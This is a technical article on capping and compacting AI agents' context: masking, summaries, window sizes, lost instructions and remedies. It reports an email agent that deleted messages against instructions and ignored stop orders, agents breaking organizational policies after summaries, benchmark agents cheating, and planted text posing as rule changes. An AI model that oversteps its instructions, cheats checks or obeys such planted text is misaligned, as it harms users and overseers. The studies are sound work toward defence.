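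The cost figures depend on how the researchers priced cached tokens. For Gemini, they used the cost that Google's interface reported. They ran the Qwen models on their own machines and calculated the costs from Alibaba's list prices. For Qwen3-32B, those prices were the same for cached and new tokens, which the researchers say inflated its costs. An uncapped agent reuses the most text, so the missing discount probably exaggerates how much masking saved on that model.

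With today's discounts on cached tokens, masking old observations could cost more than keeping the full history, because masking one more observation at each turn disrupts the cache much as a sliding window does. In the earlier 100-call example, masking observations after ten turns reduces the tokens read from 10.2 million to about 3.5 million. But if cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the masked run costs as much as 2 million full-price tokens, compared with 1.2 million for the full history. Masking observations in batches would avoid most of that extra cost.

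Writing the summaries made up as much as 7.2% of the cost of a task. Little of their input came from the cache, because each summary covered a new stretch of history. Summaries also lengthened the runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking took 52 turns on average with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with the full history. Qwen3-Coder's runs were 15% longer with summaries than with the full history.

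Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary obscures signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. They didn't test this directly, but it fits their finding that runs became even longer, and the agent solved no more problems, when they asked the summarizing model to add criticism and advice. But summaries don't always lengthen runs compared with masking. On Qwen3-32B without thinking, runs with masking were 13% longer than runs with the full history, and summaries cost the least of the three.

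Combining the two methods did better than using either alone in a smaller test of 50 problems with Qwen3-Coder. The harness masked old observations from the start and summarized only once 43 turns had accumulated. This cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone. The sizes mattered here too. With the original setting of 21 turns, the combination raised costs, partly because the two methods kept disrupting the cache.

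### Why ten turns became 58

The choice of ten turns came from a single sweep on 150 problems with a different model, GPT-4.1-mini. Performance peaked at ten turns and fell at twenty. One run per setting is weak evidence for an exact optimum, and the models in the main study might have done best with a different window size.

When Lindenbauer and colleagues moved to OpenHands, another harness for coding agents, a window of ten turns performed far worse. After they raised it to 58, masking again matched summaries on both cost and problems solved. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 problems and reported only those two window sizes, so 58 worked but may not be the best setting.

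Their explanation is that the two harnesses treat failed attempts differently. SWE-agent removes retries caused by syntax errors from the history, while OpenHands keeps them. If an agent needs three attempts to write a valid edit, those attempts take up one turn in SWE-agent's history and three in OpenHands'. Ten turns of OpenHands history can therefore contain much less useful work than ten turns of SWE-agent history. Anyone who copies a window size from a published agent should check what that agent's harness removes from the history.

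### What other tests of window size found

An early result seemed to favour small windows. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending-machine business with $500 in cash and a daily fee of $2. They ordered stock by email, set prices and could save notes. Most saw the last 30,000 tokens of their history. Backlund and Petersson also tested GPT-4o mini with 10,000 and 60,000 tokens, in five runs per size, and it did worse with more history.

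Five runs are too few to establish whether a shorter history helps when results vary so much. At 30,000 tokens, only two of the five runs ended with more money than they started with. GPT-4o mini is also far weaker than current models, so the result may not apply to them. The agents with less history didn't use their notes noticeably more, so note-taking probably doesn't explain why they did better.

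Other data in the study suggest that a full window wasn't the main cause of failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the date the window filled and the date sales stopped was only 0.167. A typical failure began when an agent assumed that goods had arrived because the expected delivery date had come. It tried to stock the machine, got an error and pursued an imaginary emergency. In one run, the agent reported the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Checking the inventory again later would have prevented this kind of failure at any window size.

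*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested larger windows with newer models. Its agents ran a simulated startup for a year, choosing contracts and assigning staff. The harness showed each agent the last 20, 30, 40 or 50 turns and kept the agent's own notes in the system prompt. Three of the four models earned the most with 30 turns, and all four did worse as the window grew beyond their best size. GPT-5.4 Mini's average final funds more than doubled between 20 and 30 turns, but its average at 20 was low because it went bankrupt in two of its three runs.

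GPT-5.4, the stronger version, did best with a window of 20 turns. With 30, it never learned to accept, assign and start a job in one turn, and it completed over 60% fewer jobs. The study didn't test windows smaller than 20 turns, so the best size for GPT-5.4 may be lower. The study ran each setting only three times, so its results support testing each model separately more than they support any particular window size.

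In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), agents with a moderate window produced a complete itemization, the main measure, more often than agents with a very small window or no cap.

| Window | Complete itemization | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74.0% | 425,000 |
| 5 | 79.0% | 535,000 |
| 10 | 80.0% | 820,000 |
| No cap | 71.0% | 1,481,000 |
| 5, with a short summary | 91.6% | 553,000 |

Doubling the window from 5 to 10 raised the score by one point and used 53% more tokens. Keeping the window at 5 and adding a summary raised it by nearly 13 points and used about 3% more tokens. The small windows had left out the record of what the agent had finished, and without it the agent tended to stop too early. A designer who finds a window too short should therefore check what information is missing before lengthening it.

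An average over several tasks can also hide opposite effects. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) tested histories of 3, 5 and 10 with Claude Opus 4.5. The average rate of successful actions peaked at 33.3% with a history of 5 and fell to 20.0% with 10. The longer history cut the rate from 50% to zero on one benchmark but raised it from zero to 40% on another. A window of 5 would have been the best choice on average but a poor one for the second benchmark.

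Some tasks need a long record. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), models learned by experiment over 188 trials while seeing only the last 12, 24, 48 or 120. Most were less accurate with smaller windows, probably because an early trial could teach the model something that no later trial repeated, as with the instruction about the toll road.

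The choice of window size also depends on how success is measured. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) tested a small trained model on tasks in which each step built on earlier ones. At 16 steps, a view limited to the two most recent items produced more correct actions in 19 of 20 tasks and tied in the other. Yet only 4 of the 20 runs reached the end, so counting correct actions alone would have made the small window look more successful than it was. The tasks also favoured recency, because the next step in a chain usually needs the newest item.

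### Stronger models may gain less

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, kept the window at five turns and varied the model and the search engine. Their agents answered difficult questions by searching and reading pages, and could reopen any page the harness had masked.

Masking helped most when a mid-strength model had a good search engine. Qwen3.5-35B's score rose from 62.9% to 74.6%. With the same search engine, GPT-OSS-120B, which already scored 79.4%, gained only 0.1 points, and Tongyi-DeepResearch fell from 80.7% to 79.6%. With a weak search engine, the gain was limited because the agents had found little useful evidence. Zhang and colleagues argue that weaker models need help ignoring irrelevant pages, while stronger ones can ignore them without help and sometimes need something the harness has masked.

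Masking corrects some answers and spoils others, so it can have an effect even when the net change is near zero. It corrected about as many answers as it spoiled for GPT-OSS-120B, and about three for each one it spoiled for Qwen3.5-35B. The agents also used more tokens on the spoiled answers, because they searched again and reopened pages to recover what they had lost.

The pattern has exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B lost 4.8 points on one set of live web questions and gained 8.0 on another, so the effect depends on the task as well as the model. The study also left out the leading proprietary models. Still, its results give designers reason to retest the window after switching to a stronger model, since a cap that helped the weaker model by removing distractions may deprive the stronger one of useful evidence.

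### Measuring how far back decisions reach

A designer can get a better starting value for N from the agent's own log than from published results. The useful measurement is the *look-back* of each decision, the distance to the oldest fact it needs:

```
look_back(decision):
    for each fact the decision needs:
        find the newest entry that states the fact correctly
    return the distance to the oldest of these entries
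```

The newest entry in the log has a distance of 1, so a window of N events covers every decision whose look-back is N or less. Look-back should be measured to the newest correct statement of each fact. If the café agent checked the stock 50 events ago and again 3 events ago, the decision to order milk needs only the second reading.

The runs used to set the window should keep the full history, because an agent can't use a fact that a cap has hidden. The designer then selects the decisions that commit the agent to something, such as orders, payments and messages, and marks which facts from the history each decision needed. The agent's written reasoning helps with this but may leave out a fact that influenced the decision. In doubtful cases, the designer can remove the entry containing the fact and repeat the decision several times to see whether the action changes. Someone who knows the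 job should also mark facts that the agent overlooked, or the designer will count the agent's mistakes as normal behaviour.

Suppose the designer examines 200 decisions this way. For 180 of them, all the information needed is in the last 12 events. Another 10 depend on something 13 to 40 events back. The remaining 10 depend on the opening instruction, which may be hundreds of events back, but on nothing else older than 12 events.

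| Setting | Decisions covered | Past events in each call |
|---|---|---|
| Last 12 events | 180 (90%) | 12 |
| Last 12, opening instruction pinned | 190 (95%) | 13 |
| Last 40 events | 190 (95%) | 40 |
| Last 40, opening instruction pinned | 200 (100%) | 41 |

Pinning one instruction covers as many extra decisions as adding 28 events to the window. If an event averages 200 tokens, those 28 events add 5,600 tokens to each call, or 1.12 million over 200 decisions. At Fable 5.2's full input price of $8 per million tokens, the added events cost about $9, or 90 cents for each of the ten extra decisions they cover. That is worth paying to avoid a duplicate order for £500 of coffee, but not to avoid repeating a free stock check.

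Before widening the window, the designer should look at the ten decisions in the middle group. If they all involve orders that haven't arrived yet, a 12-event window plus a line listing open orders would cover them. If they have nothing in common, the wider window is the simpler remedy. The cost of each missed decision matters more than the percentage of decisions covered, because the rare decision that depends on an old fact may be the one that spends the most money.

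How far back agents look varies greatly with the kind of work. Zhang and colleagues' search agents mostly reopened the page they had just found or the first page, and seldom one from the middle. A short window that always keeps the opening material would suit that pattern. Coding agents may need more from the middle. *ContextWeaver* (2026) describes a method that chooses which observations to keep by tracing how steps depend on one another. Excluding the two newest steps, 56–57% of the observations it kept in full were more than six steps back, so the study's baseline six-step window would have dropped them. On SWE-EVO, a set of software tasks, agents solved 23.8% of the tasks with the six-step window, 29.4% with the full history and 31.7% with the selective method.

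Errors are another candidate for pinning. Zhang and colleagues masked messages about failed tool calls only as a test. The share of failed attempts to open a page then rose from 18.6% to 22.6% with one model and from 20.4% to 24.6% with another, since the agents could no longer see what had gone wrong. A harness that pins errors needs a way to remove them once the agent has solved the problem, or they will accumulate.

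It helps to record each look-back in events, turns, tokens and minutes, since the log contains all four. The best unit for the window is usually the one in which the look-backs vary least. If a purchasing agent always needs the last two days of deliveries, which may be 5 events or 500, a time limit will fit better than any count. When the harness cuts history in blocks, N has to be the window's size just after a cut, when the agent sees the least history.

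A sample of 200 decisions can still miss rare cases where the agent needs history from outside the window. If no decision in the sample needs such history, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, by the usual approximation of 3 divided by the sample size. This approximation assumes that the decisions are independent, but decisions in the same run often depend on the same facts. A sample from four long runs is therefore less informative than one of the same size from a hundred short runs.

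Look-back also shows only what a window must include, not whether the extra history does harm. In the repeated games of The Memory Curse, for example, agents often cooperated best when they saw only one or two rounds. The measured N is therefore a starting point for a trial that includes a smaller window, a larger one and the full history. The designer should repeat the measurement after changing the model, the harness or the sources of events.

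## What a cap leaves out and how the damage shows

Any window shorter than the run omits part of the history, and the consequences depend on which part. If the café agent loses an old stock reading, it calls the stock tool again, but if it loses the owner's instruction to ask before changing supplier, it may change supplier without asking. The table lists five kinds of missing information, each with its visible symptom and a check that catches it.

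| What is missing | Café example | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction | "Ask me before changing supplier" | The agent breaks a rule it used to follow | Compare each action with a list of the rules in force before running it |
| Commitment | A promise to pay an invoice by the 15th | The agent contradicts itself or fails to do what it agreed | Compare outgoing messages and payments with a list of open promises |
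| Identifier or other exact value | The supplier's order number | The agent invents a value or uses an old one | Look up every number, name and address in a tool call in the full log or the source system |
| Failed attempt | The supplier's site rejected an order with no delivery slot | The agent repeats work | Count calls that repeat an earlier call whose result has left the window |
| Slow trend | Milk goes up by a penny a week | Each decision looks reasonable, but together they are poor | Calculate the figure from the full log and compare it with what the agent assumed |

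All these checks need the full log or a list built from it, because the agent's own text no longer contains the missing item.

### Why the gap is hard to see

The shortened text may not show that anything is missing. When a recency window drops turns 1 to 40, turn 41 directly follows the system prompt, and the result reads like the record of a shorter job. *Ghost in the Context* (2026), a study of how rules get lost before they reach a model, describes the typical case, in which the model has the question and the material for answering it but no longer has the rule that governs the answer. The model can't tell whether a rule was dropped or never given.

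A summary can make the loss even harder to notice, because it looks complete. *Ghost in the Context* warns that a summarized rule can still sound like a rule while permitting more than the original did. For example, "never order from a new supplier without asking me" might become "owner likes to be consulted about suppliers", and the agent could then order first and tell the owner afterwards.

Zhu and colleagues argue that these errors also compound, because later steps build on the faulty text. They report no measurements of this, but experiments later in 2026 found that rules disappeared as one summary replaced another.

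### An email agent that stopped asking

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, reported on X that OpenClaw, an open-source assistant running on her Mac mini, had begun deleting her email against her instructions. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her posts on a blog and describes the accompanying screenshot.

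The same arrangement had worked on a small test inbox, for weeks according to the Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). Yue says that the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost the instruction when a summary replaced the earlier conversation. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she sent four messages, first asking what the agent was doing and then telling it to stop. The agent kept issuing delete commands until she ran to the computer.

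The diagnosis is Yue's own, and accounts of the damage differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it reportedly attempted to delete emails. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a follow-up in which Yue says she had already removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, and hadn't yet worked out whether she had missed one. The lost instruction explains why the agent began deleting, but not why it ignored her orders to stop, since those were the newest messages in the conversation.

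Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-created the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They told the agent to suggest deletions but not to carry them out, let it work until its context passed 100,000 tokens, replaced the history with a summary and sent a message such as "continue". None of the 100 sessions contained an unauthorized deletion before the summary, and 30 contained one afterwards.

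The instruction survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. Agents deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost it (37%) and in 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). Repeating the instruction in the first message after the summary reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction clearly made deletions more likely, but most agents that lost it deleted nothing, and some that could read it deleted email anyway.

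### How often instructions disappear

Unlike a recency window, a summary is supposed to keep important instructions no matter how old they are, so most of the research has measured how often summaries keep them.

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 instructions, such as a requirement to wait for approval, and inserted them into records of chat, tool use and web research, each about 100,000 tokens long. The instruction normally came in the first user message. The methods they tested kept 17% of the instructions on average. Keeping only the five newest turns preserved at most 0.4%.

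The chat records were especially hard because the researchers had made each one by joining about 128 separate conversations. A summarizing model might well treat an instruction from the first conversation as expired, even though it was worded to apply "for the rest of this session". Length also affected retention, which reached about 90% with tool-use records of only 10,000 tokens.

A second test replaced the artificial records with 126 instructions that people had written in real software issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. The five-turn window did better here, at 17.5%, because the agents had sometimes restated the instruction. A designer can't rely on agents to do this, but it shows why the same window may lose an instruction in one run and keep it in another.

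Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured whether agents broke a policy after a summary replaced the history that contained it. Each test session began with a company policy, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, continued with routine work and ended with a request that conflicted with the policy. Chen ran nine such tasks three times on each of seven models, for 189 sessions per condition. The agents never broke the policy with the full history in view, but they broke it in 30% of sessions after the summary replaced the history. When given no policy at all, they took the prohibited action in 47% of sessions.

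The violation rate depended on how the harness shortened the history. It reached 38% when the harness kept only recent turns and 26% with an ordinary summary, but stayed at zero when the harness always kept the oldest turn, which contained the policy. Chen also tested AutoGen, a Microsoft agent library whose buffer keeps only recent messages. In that test, an agent built on DeepSeek-V4 broke the policy in all 20 runs.

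To rule out other effects of shortening, Chen gave one model, GLM-5.1, the same summary with and without the policy. The model broke the policy 60% of the time when the summary left it out and never when the summary included it. Chen deliberately made the tasks severe. The obvious way to fulfil each final request was to break the rule, and the summaries had to be very short, so the 30% figure is a poor estimate of how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

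Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organization, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as protecting personal data. Models learn the general norms in training, so they often follow them without a reminder, but they can learn a café's rule about suppliers only from the text. A capped agent can therefore do well on a test made up of obviously dangerous requests and still break the organization's own rules.

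In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents had to rebuild existing programs from scratch. The first message gave three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet and write an original implementation. The summarizing prompt asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Models differed widely, from 0.51 missing rules per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The GPT models dropped more rules and also went through more summaries, which may explain part of the rise over time.

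The cheating in these runs began before the first summary, so a rule missing from the summary does not explain it. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead lead to the omission, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to write it into its summary.

The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a summary. The summaries dropped 19% of the instructions overall: 6.2% of descriptions of what to build, 35.9% of instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of limits on what to change. Models seem to keep the information needed to continue the task when they write a summary, and that doesn't include prohibitions. The researchers didn't measure whether dropping instructions changed the outcome of these sessions.

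### Commitments that refer to missing text

Commitments are easily lost under a cap because people often make them by referring to something said earlier. If the café agent offers the owner three delivery plans and the owner replies "go with the second", the agent can't tell which plan the owner chose once the list has left the window.

Kim and Koch (2026), in *How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?*, tested this with short invented conversations about bookings. In one version the user stated the choice directly, and in the other the user accepted an earlier offer by its number. Their harness kept all of the user's messages and the three newest messages of any kind. It preserved everything needed in all 64 direct cases but in none of the 64 that depended on an offer, because the offers came from the agent and the harness kept only the user's older messages. A plain recency window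 of the same length preserved everything needed in 20 of 64 cases of each kind.

The researchers had told the model, Qwen2.5-14B, to leave a value blank if the text didn't settle it. When the offer was missing, the model left the item blank in 23 of 63 responses and named one in the other 40. When the researchers restored the offer, correct answers rose from 3 to 42 out of 64. The test is small, and a second model failed even with the full history, so the rates mean little for current agents. But any model would have the same underlying problem, since none can recover an offer it can't see. The harness can catch such cases by checking that every message an acceptance refers to is still in the context.

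### Repeated work

When a cap removes earlier results and failed attempts, agents tend to repeat work. *ContextWeaver* counted how often coding agents issued a read command identical to an earlier one. With a window of six observations, agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this 2.3 times per task, and agents built on Kimi-K2.5 did it 17.0 times. When the harness kept observations that later steps depended on, the counts fell to 1.2 and 6.3.

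When an agent rereads a file because the window dropped the first read, it wastes tokens but recovers the content. Other rereads are necessary because the file has changed. A high number of rereads is therefore a reason to check what the window drops, even when the agent finishes its tasks.

### A third of the results cut in a nearly empty window

*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of hidden loss. It covers an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems from kernel traces, which are logs of low-level events in the operating system. The model had a window of 400,000 tokens, and the largest prompt across 720 runs contained about 23,000, or 5.75% of that. Yet the harness cut 3,827 of the 11,189 tool results, about a third, before the model read them.

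The cause was a limit on the length of each result. The tools returned data as JSON, a text format made up of named fields in sequence. When a result was too long, the harness kept the beginning and deleted the rest, which always left invalid JSON. Because the fields always came in the same order, the cuts kept removing the same ones. Among 742 calls with cut results, one list of containers (the isolated units in which programs run) reached the model in 4.7% of calls, while another list from the same results reached it in 99.3%.

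The order of the fields also determined which faults the agent had evidence for. Faults that started a new process during the trace appeared in the list that usually reached the agent, and it correctly diagnosed between 40 and 55 of every 60. It correctly diagnosed only between 0 and 24 of every 60 faults in containers that were already running, which appeared only in the list that usually didn't reach it. Sehgal and colleagues had previously attributed this gap to the limits of kernel traces.

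The match doesn't prove that the cut caused the gap, since faults in running containers may be harder to find for other reasons. The researchers had also added two analysis tools when they repaired the harness, so comparing results before and after would have mixed the effects of the two changes. They therefore put the defect back while keeping the agent, model, tools and task fixed. The table gives the results for faults that start a new process, with medians for the work done.

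| Harness | Culprit found | Tool calls | Computations | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 18 | 567,000 |
| Results cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 32 | 5% more |
| Results cut, fields in reverse order | 15 of 15 | 76 | 36 | 14% more |
| Fields in reverse order, nothing cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 16 | 12% fewer |

The researchers had predicted that reversing the fields would lower accuracy, because the cut would then remove the list that identified the faulty process. The list was removed, but the agent still found the process every time. It was the busiest process in the trace, so it came first in every sorted table the agent produced and survived the cut. The agent reached the same answer with either field order, but made 28% more tool calls with the normal order and 43% more with the reversed order.

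Their new rule, based on this, is that a cut reduces accuracy only where the agent has "no second route to the answer", and that it causes extra work before it causes errors. For example, a quiet fault in a container that was already running may leave evidence in only one field, so if that field is cut, the agent can't find the evidence elsewhere.

It is unclear whether the cut caused the accuracy gap. In one real trace from a system of 21 containers, the cut removed all 128 records of the relevant kind. The agent named the faulty service in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and in none of 5 with the cut. If the cut made no difference, all three successes would still occur in the repaired runs about 12% of the time by chance. The other three repaired runs failed for reasons unrelated to missing data.

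The usual measures would not have revealed the problem. The window was nearly empty, and the extra calls hardly affected running time because agents spend most of it waiting for the model. A log of what the model received can't reveal the problem either, because the missing data was cut before it reached the model. To catch it, the harness has to record each result's length before and after cutting and check that the shortened version is still valid.

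Other software also cuts tool results. Among seven agent frameworks, Sehgal and colleagues found one that keeps only the first 500 characters of tool output and another that deletes the middle of any output over 20,000 characters. An agent with no cap on its history may therefore still have a cap on each result.

### When the agent has nowhere else to look

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, directly tested how much a second route to a fact matters. An agent saw a fact, worked through routine steps until the fact had left its 24,000-token window, and then had to use it to choose among ten options. The agent could look the fact up again in only some of the episodes.

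| Model | Fact can be looked up | Fact cannot be looked up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 200 of 200 | 15 of 200 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

With the full history, both models succeeded in at least 198 of 200 episodes of either kind. GPT-6 Luna's 15 successes are about what guessing would produce. In a larger set of 400 episodes with no way to recover the fact, it chose an option in 387 and was right in 31. Claude Haiku 5.5 never chose one. Haiku's score is lower, but its failure is easier to detect because a blank answer can trigger an alarm, while a guess looks like any other answer. The tests used artificial episodes and one model from each company, so they don't show which company's models guess more in general.

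A designer can sort the contents of a real log by whether the agent can look them up again. The café agent can get an order number from the supplier and a stock level from the stock tool. An owner's instruction often exists only in the conversation, and once the cap removes it, the agent has no reason to ask about it.

Lookups also use extra tokens. GPT-6 Luna used 31% more tokens on the final step and its lookups than it did with the full history. Over whole episodes, the window used fewer tokens than the full history but cost 2.9 to 4.0 times as much, because dropping old turns disrupted prompt caching.

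### Trends too slow for the window

A window can hide a slow trend even when it includes every recent event. Suppose the café buys milk once a week and the supplier adds a penny to the price each time, starting from 90p a litre. By the thirtieth order the price is £1.19, an increase of 32%. A window that holds the last four orders shows only a rise from £1.16 to £1.19, less than 3%, so the agent sees no reason to look for another supplier.

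Pinning one old entry doesn't tell the agent how steadily the price has risen, because that information is spread across many entries. A summary may also fail if the model writing it omits each small change as unimportant. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier test in which an agent that summarized its context scored 70.5 on a web research benchmark and 0.1 on a task whose answer depended on almost every line of the input. That task didn't involve trends over time, but a trend also depends on many small entries. Ordinary software can calculate the price change over a month and a year from the full log, and flag any order the agent places without accounting for that change.

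### When leaving history out is harmless or useful

Salle and colleagues also give the best evidence that an agent can lose much of its history and still do its job. They forced a summary whenever the history reached a threshold, which they varied from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, so some agents lost their full history many more times than others. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 performed about as well at every threshold, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a test of reproducing research papers fell from about 0.60 at the higher thresholds to 0.38 at the lowest.

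The researchers attribute the good results to the tasks. Each had one fixed goal and no new instructions from a user, and the agents saved their progress in files they could reread. In other work, omitting history is usually harmless if the goal and rules stay in view, the agent can easily recover dropped facts, and it has a reason to check before doing anything irreversible. The score must also reflect what matters, because these benchmarks measured the finished work and would not have detected many broken rules.

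Leaving out old material can help when it is misleading. Kim and Koch gave a model three passages from long conversations instead of ten, on 1,100 questions. The average score fell by 5.5 points out of 100, but it rose by 11.4 points on the questions the model should have declined to answer, possibly because the model had less material to build a wrong answer from. However, the scoring was unreliable, so the result doesn't establish that the model declined correctly more often.

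Old history can also keep an agent stuck. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes an agent in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, that got an unexpected result and decided its task was impossible. It then repeated the command "exit" until the harness clipped its history. Agents with periodically clipped history did better overall than agents with the full history, although some failed because the clipping had removed information they needed.

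*When History Is Multimodal* (2026) explains such gains as the benefit of a fresh attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds 49% of the time. Clearing the history between attempts helps only if each attempt can succeed by itself, because it also removes evidence that the agent needs to combine across attempts. The attempts must also be likely enough to go differently. If the supplier's site rejects every order that has no delivery slot, an agent that forgets the rejection may submit the same order again.

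## Keeping older information available

An agent with a short window can still act on old information if the harness supplies it another way. Common ways are pinned items, a record of the current state, summaries of older history, notes the agent writes for itself, and retrieval from a stored log.

| Addition | What it preserves | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned items | Exact wording | Space in every call | Nobody pinned the item, or nobody removed it when it expired |
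| State record | Current values | Designing the fields and keeping them correct | An important fact has no field |
| Summary | The gist of a long stretch | A model's output and a broken cache | Rules and exact values disappear or change meaning |
| Notes | Whatever the agent thought worth keeping | Tokens to write and reread | A passing remark becomes a lasting rule |
| Retrieval | Everything, in its original form | An extra call for each lookup | The agent doesn't look |

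### Pinned items

Pinning is useful for text that exists only in the conversation and whose exact wording matters, such as "ask me before changing supplier". The harness inserts the text unchanged into every call, so a 30-token rule adds only 3,000 tokens to a run of 100 calls.

In Chen's tests, pinning the company policy reduced violations after a summary from 50% to zero. It worked equally well when the harness pinned 15 irrelevant rules beside the relevant one. Agents with the pinned policy completed 99% of the actions it allowed, compared with 90% when they read the policy in the full history, so pinning didn't make them overcautious.

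Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to catch rules that arrive in the middle of a run. It reads each user message and copies any constraint into a separate list, which the harness adds after each summary. This preserved 90% to 95% of the instructions, depending on the type of record, compared with 1% to 12% for the summaries alone. When a model had to choose between an action that followed the instruction and one that broke it, the list raised correct choices from about 54%, close to guessing, to between 93% and 96%. Asking the summarizing model to look for constraints helped much less, and retention in chat records stayed below 40%.

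The small model took at most 13 seconds to read the user messages in a 100,000-token history. But it only adds rules to the list, so a harness that ran for weeks would also need a way to remove rules the owner had withdrawn.

An attacker can try to imitate any method of changing pinned rules. In Chen's tests, violations rose from zero to 17% when planted text was worded as a replacement for the pinned policies. Chen concludes that changes to the rules need a trusted channel outside the text the model reads. For the café, this could be a settings page that only the owner can open.

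A model can also overlook a rule that is in its context. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes how *Openjiuwen*'s harness addresses this by repeating the task briefing after the latest observation, before every model call.

### A record of the current state

A state record can replace the history altogether. Badhe, Tiwari and Chung (2026), in *SKILL.state*, describe a harness in which the model reads only

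(procedure, state, latest observation)

The model writes its reasoning, a change to the state and an action. Software checks the change and merges it into the record:

new state = old state ⊕ change

The symbol ⊕ means that the change overwrites the fields it names, deletes those it marks as empty and leaves the rest unchanged. The harness then discards the reasoning.

The researchers tested this with Gemini 3 Flash in a simulated warehouse of 500 shelves, where the agent had to store, move and ship items. They gave the other methods about the same amount of prompt space to separate the effect of the record from that of a shorter prompt. The table gives the results for runs of 100 steps.

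| What the model reads | Average prompt, in characters | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 36,362 | 84% |
| Newest turns only | 1,800 | 18% |
| History pruned by a compression program | 1,810 | 22% |
| Summary with a size limit | 1,840 | 52% |
| State record | 1,905 | 94% |

The paper gives the shared limit in tokens in one place and in characters in another, but its token totals are consistent with a limit in characters. The window was therefore only a few hundred tokens long, so its 18% result is a poor guide to how a window of ordinary size would perform. The warehouse also suits a state record unusually well, because the designer knows in advance that the agent will need to know which item is on which shelf.

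The advantage was smaller in less structured work. An agent with only a state record solved 54.2% of a set of computer-security challenges, compared with 46.4% for the best alternative. In simulated customer service for a shop, it completed 58.3% of tasks, compared with 51.7% for an agent that also had the full transcript. Adding the transcript usually lowered the score, although it helped in one 25-step test. One likely reason is that agents rely on outdated facts that remain in the transcript. When the researchers secretly moved an item in the warehouse, agents with a history kept acting on the old location for five to eight turns, while the agent with only a state record corrected itself as soon as an alert arrived.

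A weaker model may damage the record when updating it. Gemma 4 31B scored only 42% over 100 steps, and in 68% of its errors it had dropped entries that it should have left alone. Badhe and colleagues also say that a state record doesn't work when nobody knows the right fields in advance, when a fact's importance becomes clear only after the agent has discarded it, or when the task is to explain the history itself. For example, a record of the café's current milk price can't show that the price has risen every week.

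Where possible, software should fill in the record from a reliable source. For example, the trading agent's harness gets the agent's holdings from the broker. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) follows this principle by keeping the task's state outside the agent's work and updating it only with facts verified in the environment.

The record's position affects how much text the model must reprocess, because every update invalidates the cache for the text after it. The harness in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* avoids this by adding its progress notices at the end of the prompt and removing them after the call, so they never become part of the history.

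### What a summary keeps

A summary can shorten any kind of history, including reasoning that has no obvious place in a state record. Its contents depend partly on the prompt. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the summary prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt calls for progress and decisions, constraints and preferences, remaining steps, and critical data, to be handed off to another model that will resume the task.

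Anthropic's 2025 guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommends tuning the summarization prompt on records of complex agent runs, first so that the summary captures everything relevant, then to cut what is superfluous. After summarizing, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also puts the five most recently used files back into the context so that the agent has their exact text.

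Better prompts haven't solved the loss of instructions described earlier. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that this loss comes from rewriting text, not from shortening it, because agents using observation masking, which rewrites nothing, solved as many coding problems as agents using summaries. But those coding tests didn't measure whether instructions survived, and Wang and colleagues' five-turn window lost nearly every instruction without rewriting any text. A simpler explanation for the difference is that masking keeps the user's messages and a recency window drops them. A harness can therefore summarize the agent's work and keep the user's messages in full.

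### Masking first, then summarizing

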